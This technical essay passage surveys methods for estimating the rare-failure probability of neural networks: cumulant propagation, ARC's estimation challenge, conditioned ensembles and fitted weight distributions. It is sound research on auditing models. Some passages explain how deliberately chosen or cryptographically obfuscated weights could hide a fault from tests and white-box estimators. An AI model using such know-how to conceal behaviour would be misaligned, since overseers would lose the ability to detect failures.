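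Both inputs to this calculation are hard to obtain. Even if no run failed, a developer would need 299 runs to establish that the failure rate is at most 1%. To learn how often the test misses a fault, the developer needs many networks known to have it. Researchers can plant faults, but the test may catch planted faults more easily than natural ones.

A second test may not reduce the risk tenfold again. Suppose that half of the faulty networks that pass the first test have a fault neither test can detect, and that the tests miss the other faults independently. After both tests, about 0.05% of the remaining networks are faulty, compared with 0.01% if all the misses had been independent. Further tests of the same kind would barely reduce the 0.05%.

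The calculation also assumes that the developer discards the networks that fail. If the developer instead adjusts the training until a network passes, the adjusted recipe has a new run ensemble, and the old figures of 1% and one tenth may not apply to it. The adjustment might remove the fault or only the signs of it that the test detects.

Someone who deliberately chooses a network's weights can give the network a property that random draws almost never have, while making the weights pass efficient tests of randomness. Base rates from an ensemble therefore do not apply to such a network.

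## Estimators that are accurate on average over random weights

Wu and colleagues, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimate a network's average output over random inputs with its weights held fixed, which is a quenched average. They calculate this estimate from the network's own weights, whereas base rates predict a network's behavior from that of other networks. They use the ensemble only to bound the estimate's error. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and each weight is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 2/n, where n is the width.

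The usual way to estimate such an average is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. Its squared error falls as 1/N. Wu and colleagues' method doesn't run the network on any inputs. Applying the method's average error bound to one network is still a direct inference, but a good one if the network is untrained and nobody picked its seed.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

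The method, cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution, with higher orders adding more detail. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, both in single neurons and in groups of them. In a Gaussian distribution every cumulant above order two is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

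The calculation starts from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants. After multiplication by a weight matrix, each new mean is a weighted sum of the old means, and each new covariance is a sum of old covariances, each multiplied by two weights. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. The activation function is harder to handle, because each cumulant of its output can depend on infinitely many cumulants of its input. The method keeps the leading terms and ignores nearly all cumulants above a chosen order K.

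We can work through one layer by hand. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons that compute z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and the covariance is 0.180. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes

s = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

The variable s has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If we stop at order two, we treat s as Gaussian with standard deviation 0.568, so the average of ReLU(s) is 0.399 × 0.568, or about 0.227.

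The correct value is 0.178, so this estimate is 27% too high. The error arises because s is far from Gaussian. It is exactly 0 on the 35% of inputs where z₁ and z₂ are both negative. In wider layers, such sums are much closer to Gaussian. If s combined 256 independent neurons with weights of equal size, half positive and half negative, the same estimate would be off by only about 0.04%, and the fourth-order cumulant would account for nearly all of that error.

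Not every truncation error shrinks with width. If z₁ and z₂ have covariance k, their ReLU outputs have covariance

0.25k + 0.080k² + 0.007k⁴ + ….

Two different neurons in a random network of width 256 typically have a covariance of around 0.06, so the first term alone is off by about 2%. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, for which k = 1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate Gaussian variances exactly and treat repeated neurons at higher orders similarly. When K is odd, they also track a single number that summarizes the cumulants of order K + 1. In tests without these two corrections, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

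### The theorem and the tests

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their basic method, like sampling, reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in a time of order n²/ε². Storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling. This version works only when ε² is at most of order 1/n², so the user must want a fairly precise answer. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it to general activation functions with more work.

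The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested the method on random ReLU networks, averaging the error over all the outputs of five networks for each setting. It used about 17 billion random inputs to find the correct values. Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling on width-256 networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient on those with four. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

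For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, guessing zero is better than sampling once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. With four hidden layers and K = 3, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities around 1 in 570,000, and it still beat every alternative they tried at probabilities approaching 1 in 57 million.

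That is far beyond what testing could achieve on the same budget, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because an estimate with a typical error of ε is of little use when the true probability is much smaller than ε. The evidence is the average error over 205 random networks, grouped by their true probabilities. The chosen event also suits the method because it concerns the tail of one nearly Gaussian sum. A rare failure that depends on an unusual combination of many neurons could be much harder to estimate.

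### Depth and the White-Box Estimation Challenge

Each layer adds error, but the theorem treats depth as a constant. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers of width n. The ratio L/n, called the effective depth, also measures how far a random network is from its Gaussian limit. With eight hidden layers of width 256 and K = 4, their method did worse than sampling.

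In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that ARC's own methods break down as depth grows, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. Entrants could use any method. Given the weights of a random ReLU network, each program had to estimate the average value of every neuron in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. The table compares the networks in each round with those in ARC's main test.

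| Setting | Width n | Hidden layers L | L/n | (L/n)³, relative to the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's main test | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 1 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 8 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 512 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 1 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organizers then chose wider and shallower networks for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

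The participant jamesrahenry compiled *A technique census of Phase 1* from entrants' public write-ups, with help from a language model. The census is incomplete because most high scorers published nothing. One entrant found that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. Errors in the estimated means pass through each layer almost undiminished, and each layer adds more error.

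The better entries improved on plain sampling by choosing inputs carefully. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so entrants could average over the length of the input exactly. They then had to choose only its direction, and several teams used the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions. In an August update, jamesrahenry (2026) describes a new cumulant method that cut the squared error of the third-order method by 77% at the last layer. The new method's error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread directions.

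Some of the improvements relied on properties of the ensemble. One entrant multiplied the second-order estimates by 0.992, a constant fitted to many random networks, and reduced the squared error by about two thirds. This works because depth biases the estimates by almost the same proportion in nearly every such network. Nothing suggests that 0.992 would also be right for a trained network.

The contest has no final results yet. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks when it announced Phase 2. The Phase 1 ranking is already evidence against ARC's prediction at that depth, although a better method that avoids sampling may exist.

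### Why training breaks the guarantee

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the cumulants it omits have little combined effect. In a trained network, specific high-order cumulants can become important, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges.

Suppose training produces four neurons that each equal +1 or −1 equally often, and whose product is always +1. Any three of them are independent, so all their joint cumulants up to order three are zero. A later neuron that switches on only when all four equal +1 will do so on 1/8 of inputs. A method with K = 3 would treat the four neurons as independent and estimate 1/16. If training had made the product always −1, the later neuron would never switch on, but the method would still estimate 1/16.

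A wide random network has a huge number of fourth-order cumulants. Its weights combine them at random, so their effects are small and mostly cancel. But gradient descent can build a neuron whose behavior depends on one of them. The network then belongs to a narrower class, for which an estimator's average error over random weights no longer predicts its error.

In an ARC experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the loss at each step. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent on samples. They suggest the estimates may have been worse because the network was no longer random once training began.

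ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The next step would be a procedure that updates the estimator after each training step and identifies which high-order cumulants to track. One proposal is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the general claim behind this plan. According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator that does at least as well as sampling if it receives a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation, π, can be about as long as the list of weights θ, and no human needs to be able to understand it. In the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator must satisfy

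average over c of (estimate − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)].

Here M_θ is the network, x is a random input and E_x is the average over x. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from 1/ε² random samples. The extra input c, also random, determines which question about the network the estimator must answer. Without c, π could satisfy the condition by containing the answer.

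The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it must work out the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose π suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs the estimator checks. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but with n-bit inputs a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists.

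ARC requires this because it expects that a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, a failure might require three conditions that each hold with probability one in a million. If π establishes that they are independent, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

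The principle is only a claim that π exists, so ARC has a second version called "train and explain". For every training recipe T, which produces weights T(s) from seed s, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, runs for at most a constant multiple of the training time and produces π = E(s). In effect, E tracks training and records structure as it appears. The error bound is now an average over seeds as well as over c.

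This replaces the initialization ensemble with the run ensemble. A developer with one trained network would still need a direct inference, now from the average error over runs of the recipe that produced the network. The usual defeaters apply to this inference. For example, if someone trains 100 networks and selects one by a rule that is not part of T, the expected squared error for that network could be up to 100 times the average.

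### A search for an unlucky network

ARC considers the case where selection is part of the training procedure. In its example, the training algorithm tries many random parameter settings until it finds one that happens to have a much higher average output than its structure would suggest.

Suppose each candidate network assigns 0 or 1 to 1,024 possible inputs as if by tossing a coin. The share of 1s has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points across candidates. If the algorithm tries a million candidates and keeps the one with the most 1s, that network's share will be about 57.6%. If the only advice is that the network resembles a random function, an estimator that checks 200 inputs and assumes an even split among the rest will be about 6 points too low. Sampling 200 inputs is more accurate, with a typical error of 3.5 points.

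The explaining algorithm can prevent this because it observes the search. It can record in π that the network is the most extreme of a million, so the estimator can start from 57.6%. But it cannot give a short proof, so the estimator has to use this information without checking it. ARC accepts unverified advice because the accuracy guarantee already averages over everything the recipe might do. If the advice had to be verifiable, the estimator would need more time, by a factor as large as the number of parameters, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice.

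The history of the search is a subset defeater for any inference from random networks to this one. In the "train and explain" version, the search is part of the recipe, so the reference class consists of networks selected by such a search. The developer can use that class because they have a record of training, but someone who has only the finished weights may not know about the search.

### Partly trained and very small networks

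ARC's first work on trained networks studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, which has random weights W, followed by output weights v that training adjusts. ARC first looks for an estimator that, for every v, is accurate on average over W. This does not fully cover training, because a trained v depends on W. The second step is therefore to find an algorithm that produces the advice from the full record of gradient descent.

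A badly chosen v can make the high-order cumulants the largest, so low-order cumulants are not enough for this problem. ARC instead approximates the function before the last activation by a polynomial in the inputs. The advice contains the polynomial's coefficients, and an infinite sum built from them gives each cumulant of the output. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate that sum in the time available. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 but no complete solution.

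Even tiny networks are hard when every weight is trained. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. In the family ARC has studied longest, a recurrent network takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Calculated the error rate, about 1 in 13,000, from the weights |
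| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched the efficiency of sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

For the smallest model, ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the output is linear and compared the slopes in each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this method fails for the largest of the three models. For that model, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons approximately compute. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest one. The other neurons were mostly more densely connected, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the accuracy.

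Sampling is hard to beat here because about 450 random lists are enough to measure an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 1 percentage point. ARC says that matching sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

Judging such a method also requires an ensemble, because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck. ARC suggests adding noise to the trained weights and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies. It considers retraining from different seeds a better test, but one that takes more compute. The two tests use different reference classes, since noisy copies probably share most of the original's structure, while networks trained from other seeds may have learned a different solution.

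### Doubts about the programme

Wu and colleagues call the underlying conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that one can estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. The principle is also hard to refute as long as "mechanistic" has no exact definition. When an estimator fails, a supporter can always reply that the right explanation has not been found yet.

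Mike Winer, one of the researchers, says in his account of ARC's work that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, criticized the agenda in an earlier post, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Winer replies that the post came out before much of what ARC now considers central.

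Another difficulty is that the proof assumes Gaussian inputs, while the requests people send to a language model follow no known formula. Winer proposes fitting a distribution to real examples and calculating the network's behavior on it, but says ARC has spent very little time on this. Even an accurate estimate for the fitted distribution could miss a failure that depends on a kind of request the fit leaves out.

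Deliberately hidden structure is even harder to handle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes to watch the structure form during training instead. A developer who controls the training run can do this, but someone who downloads the finished model can't.

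## Replacing the initialization distribution with one that fits the trained network

Training produces networks that almost never occur in the initialization ensemble, but a trained network may still be typical of some other distribution. If we knew that distribution, we could make direct inferences from it. The run ensemble is the obvious candidate, but nobody can write it down, and developers of the largest models usually sample from it only once. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes they can calculate from the training data or the finished weights.

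### Random networks that already fit the data

Suppose we draw random weights over and over and keep only the networks that label every training example correctly, without training any of them. These networks form the initialization ensemble conditioned on the training data. Let P(f) be the share of all random networks that compute the function f, and P(S) the share that fit the training set S. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give the share of f among the networks we keep as

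P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

Keeping only the networks that fit the data applies Bayes' rule with the initialization ensemble as the prior. In Pollock's terms, the trained network's fit to the data is a subset defeater for inferences from frequencies in the whole ensemble, so the networks we keep replace the ensemble as the reference class.

Conditioning leaves the relative frequencies of the functions that fit the training data unchanged. In the earlier example, two inputs at 60° to each other have outputs with the same sign in about 71% of wide ReLU networks. If the only training example requires a positive output on the first input, we keep half of the networks without adjusting their weights. About 71% of those also give a positive output on the second input, so the first label helps predict the second.

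In 2022, Chiang and colleagues tried "Guess & Check", which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) report in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that such methods did about as well on new data as gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks. The method becomes too slow as the training set grows. If a random network labelled each example by an independent coin toss, fitting 30 two-label examples would take about a billion draws. Random networks heavily favour some labellings, which reduces the number of draws when the correct labelling is one of them, but not enough for a realistic training set.

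### How closely gradient descent matches this sampling

Mingard and colleagues avoided drawing random weights by using the Gaussian process limit. Their main test used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, stopping each run once it labelled all of them correctly, and recorded its labels on 100 test images. They then drew a million sets of test labels from the Gaussian process, conditioned on the same training images. This calculation is approximate because it assumes an infinitely wide network and treats the labels as numerical targets of 1 and −1.

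There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The table compares this test with one in which 20% of the training labels were random and the test set had 50 images.

| | Correct training labels | 20% random labels |
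|---|---|---|
| Average test error, conditioned ensemble | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average test error, trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Share of conditioned draws whose labelling also appeared in training | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of training runs whose labelling also appeared among conditioned draws | 97.7% | 24.3% |

With correct labels, the conditioned ensemble predicts the run ensemble well. This agreement is less surprising than it seems from the number 10³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so the probability of a labelling is close to a product of one probability per image. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the same few images being difficult for both methods, to about the same degree. It is still useful for predicting which images a trained network will probably get wrong.

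With partly random labels, three quarters of the training runs ended in labellings that never appeared among the conditioned draws. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the two methods agree when some functions are far more common than others among random networks. Gradient descent then usually ends at a common function, whatever path it takes. Random labels weaken this bias, so the details of training matter more.

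Batch size and learning rate affect test error even with correct labels. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam and the cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. The conditioned ensemble does not depend on batch size or learning rate, so it gives the same prediction for all three settings.

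Two distributions over labellings can also differ despite having similar average error rates. Mingard and colleagues sampled trained outputs from the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in the kernel regime. The samples had an average error of 1.69%, between the two figures for the main test. But even ten million samples produced labellings that accounted for only 65.8% of the ordinary training runs.

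The comparison is hard to extend to rarer behaviour because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs required. Mingard and colleagues therefore used at most 100 images.

### Why optimizers depart from it

Theory gives conditions under which gradient descent would sample from a version of the conditioned ensemble that requires low loss instead of an exact fit. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that training on small batches would do this if the gradient noise had the right strength, was equally strong in every direction and did not vary with the weights. At a constant learning rate, the weights end up bouncing around an optimum, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that this movement approximates Bayesian sampling under suitable settings.

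Ordinary training does not meet these conditions. Scherlis and Belrose point out that real fluctuations are stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply. Even without fluctuations, gradient descent reduces the spread too much in these directions. Suppose two weights a and b start as independent standard normal variables and the loss is ½(a² + 10b²). Bayesian sampling gives a and b standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.30. Gradient descent multiplies a by e⁻ᵗ and b by e⁻¹⁰ᵗ after training time t, so at t = 1 their standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.00005.

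Scherlis and Belrose therefore think that training real networks probably does not amount to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. They consider it more realistic that training ends up in each separate low-loss region with probability proportional to that region's probability under the initialization ensemble, but does not sample fairly within the region. This would be enough for direct inference about any behaviour that all the networks in a region share, but not about behaviour that varies within it.

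### How improbable a trained network is

To test such hypotheses, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability that a random draw of the weights lands in a neighborhood of a given trained network, defined by the network's behaviour. The neighborhood contains every point that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights without the network's predicted probabilities differing from the original ones by more than a small amount (0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over a set of inputs).

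For a Pythia language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the neighborhood's probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This number alone does not show that the network is atypical, since any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and most such sequences are ordinary. Comparisons between networks are more informative. The estimated probability fell as training went on. They also trained one image classifier normally and another to fit its training data but do badly on a set of held-out images. The second had a smaller neighborhood at the end of training, as we would expect if networks that do well on new data are more common among those that fit the training data.

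The estimate for the Pythia model may be far too low. It implies that picking out this neighborhood from the initialization ensemble would take about 1.2 billion bits (the estimate's negative base-2 logarithm), while a plain file of 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion. Either the trained weights are so far from typical starting values that describing them with the initialization ensemble takes more bits than listing them, or the estimate leaves out most of the neighborhood, or both.

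There is good reason to doubt the estimate. In N dimensions, a region's volume is proportional to the average of rᴺ, where r is the distance to its edge in a random direction. Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has 500 axes of radius 1 and 500 of radius 0.1. Its volume is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1, so the average of r¹⁰⁰⁰ is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. But in a typical random direction, r is about 0.14 and r¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁻⁸⁵². Nearly all of the average comes from extremely rare directions, and a sample almost never contains one.

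Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often, using records of past gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps. They say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are. For the Pythia model, they also measured behaviour on only 20 pieces of text, so two networks in the same neighborhood could respond very differently to a rare request. Even an exact volume would therefore not determine the probability of a rare failure.

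### Drawing new weights from a fitted distribution

Conditioning starts from random networks and uses the training data to narrow them down. We can also start from the trained weights and fit a distribution to them. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, do this with what they call the rainbow model. It treats each neuron's incoming weights as a random draw from a distribution for its layer, and in the simplest version this distribution is Gaussian. If W is a trained weight matrix with one row for each of its n neurons, they estimate the covariance of the weights as

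C = WᵀW/n.

The initialization ensemble is the special case in which C is proportional to the identity matrix, so the weights have the same variance in every direction. Training increases the variance along some directions, which makes the neurons respond more strongly to signals in those directions.

Drawing each layer independently from its own covariance would not work. The directions that matter to the second layer depend on how the neurons in the first layer happened to encode the image, and a fresh first layer encodes it differently. The rainbow model keeps the layers matched as follows:

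1. Draw a new first layer from a Gaussian with the trained layer's covariance.
2. Run the training images through the new layer, and find the rotation A that brings its responses closest to those of the trained layer.
3. Replace the next layer's covariance C with AᵀCA, and draw that layer.
4. Repeat for the remaining hidden layers, then rotate the trained classifier at the end to match instead of redrawing it.

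The second step is to find the matrix A that minimizes the average of ‖Aφ_new(x) − φ_trained(x)‖² over the images, where φ(x) is the list of a layer's responses to image x. A standard matrix calculation gives A directly.

Guth and colleagues prove that networks drawn in this way approach a single function as their layers get wider. The guaranteed convergence is slow. With one hidden layer, halving the bound on the squared error requires making the layer at least 16 times wider. The guarantee is even weaker for measured networks, although networks trained from different seeds did respond more similarly as width grew.

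### Where redrawn networks work and where they fail

Guth and colleagues tested the model on scattering networks with seven hidden layers, trained to classify images. In these networks, the filters that compare neighbouring pixels are fixed, and training adjusts only how the network combines their outputs. At the largest width, the original network labelled 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A network with redrawn hidden layers scored 85%, and retraining its final classifier raised this to 89%. The covariances for this test came from a single trained network.

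The redrawn network makes nearly twice as many errors as the original, but it does far better than chance. Most comparable methods without learned features score below 83%. Guth and colleagues also cite one that reached 90%, so accuracy alone does not show how much of what the network learned is in the covariances.

Better evidence comes from following the weights during training. Along each main direction of the final covariance, training mostly multiplied the neurons' starting weights by a common factor. The trained matrix was therefore close to

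W ≈ G C^(1/2),

where G is the matrix of starting weights. Dividing out the covariance nearly recovers the random draw that the network started from. For these networks, training changed the distribution of the neurons but hardly changed each neuron's place in it.

A single Gaussian fits narrow networks less well. It is also inadequate for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at the widths people use in practice, where some neurons may respond to one specific kind of object. It does not fit ordinary convolutional networks either, which learn their pixel filters. Guth and colleagues suggest a mixture of several Gaussians, which would allow for groups of neurons with different roles.

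A covariance can miss a specialized neuron. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 512 has a weight of 10 along some direction and the other 511 have a weight of 0. The variance along that direction is 100/512, so every neuron in a redrawn layer has a small weight there, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A weight of 10 is now more than 22 standard deviations from the mean. If the trained network fails only when that one neuron switches on, the redrawn networks will almost certainly not have the failure, so a low failure rate among them would give no reassurance about the original.

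### Short descriptions that leave only noise

The distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would allow any form with a short enough description. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a random part and a structured part that training selected for its low loss. They leave the details to future work.

ARC takes its ideas about structure from two measures of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have very low complexity. A million random bits have a complexity of about a million, which is almost the highest possible, but they have no structure, so Kolmogorov complexity does not measure structure. Sophistication is meant to do so. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in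 which the string looks like a random member.

For example, take 500 random bits and write each one twice. The result is extremely unusual among all strings of 1,000 bits, but it is a typical member of the set of strings made of doubled bits, which takes one line of code to specify. Someone who knows the set needs only 500 more bits to identify the string, and can predict every second bit from the one before it. ARC hopes to find such a set for a trained network's weights. An estimator that is accurate for typical members of the set would then be accurate for the network.

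ARC's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. The corresponding set is the run ensemble, which consists of the networks that the algorithm produces from different seeds. This description of the weights is short but nearly useless in practice, because learning anything from it requires repeating the training. ARC, which calls many of its thoughts on this subject "half-baked", therefore considers a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

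Even with unlimited time, the shortest description can leave out structure that matters. In the earlier example of a random 250 × 1,000 matrix, training added a component of strength 0.5 that spectral tests could not detect, although it substantially changed the response to one input. Knowing this component would shorten a description of the matrix by about 180 bits. But the component consists of two directions with 1,250 coordinates in total, which take far more than 180 bits to describe accurately. It would therefore be counted as noise in the shortest description, unless the directions had a simple source, such as the difference between the average cat and the average dog in the training data.

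A short description may also exist without anyone being able to find it. A pseudorandom generator can turn a secret 128-bit key into millions of bits that look random. The generator and key together are a short description of the output, but no known method recovers the key from a good generator's output in a reasonable time. Training could likewise be easy to run but hard to reverse. ARC expects the same difficulty with finished weights, so it wants to record structure during training. It suspects that this record might take the form of programs that would produce the network, but says it does not fully understand the connection.

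### Distributions that fit too well

All of these methods can fit the network too closely. We could condition on every output that anyone has measured, replace the covariances with the weights themselves, or describe the set by listing its only member. The network would then be perfectly typical of its distribution, but we would learn nothing new from the distribution, just as we learn nothing new about Flint the dachshund from a class that contains only Flint.

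One way to exclude such classes is to limit the length of the distribution's description. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 neurons has 16,384 weights. Its full covariance contains 8,256 separate numbers, about half as many, so it could easily reproduce accidents of one training run. Guth and colleagues found that in one set of networks of this width, about 30 directions carried nearly all of the information that affected accuracy. Listing 30 directions takes fewer than 4,000 numbers, so a distribution described this way keeps much less of the original network.

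The Alignment Research Center guards against a similar problem in its matching sampling principle by requiring estimates to be good on average over many random questions. If each question is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, too many for advice of the permitted length to list every answer.

ARC also distinguishes structure, which advice should include, from accidents, which it should leave out. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits uses only the first ten, and happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice should include the fact that only those ten bits matter, but not the 49% figure, because it has no further explanation and the estimator can find it by checking the combinations.

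Pollock's projectibility condition excludes overfitted classes because what we find in some members gives us no reason to expect the same in others. A limit on length excludes them for a different reason, and the two can give different results for the same class.

Some very short descriptions pick out useless classes. "Networks from this recipe with seed 42" has one member if training is deterministic, while "networks from this recipe" has more than four billion if seeds have 32 bits. The first description is only about six bits longer, so a limit on length hardly distinguishes the two. We prefer the larger class because we believe the number 42 has nothing to do with how the network behaves, which is a judgement about projectibility.

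Useful classes can also have very long descriptions, because a full description of a recipe includes its training data. The CIFAR-10 training images take up about 1.2 billion bits without compression, while a network with 3.4 million weights takes up about 110 million. Unless we treat the images as background knowledge, the run ensemble has a longer description than the network. This problem doesn't arise for AlphaZero, which has no training set. For most networks, someone applying a length limit still has to judge what counts as background knowledge.

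Projectibility has the advantage of being partly testable, since we can fit a distribution to some facts about a network and check its predictions about others. The rainbow model has passed one such test. Guth and colleagues fitted it without using the test images, and the redrawn networks still labelled most of those images correctly. This is a reason to project approximate accuracy from the redrawn networks to the original. Projecting a rare failure would need separate evidence, because a redraw can preserve most of a network's accuracy while removing the one neuron that causes the failure.
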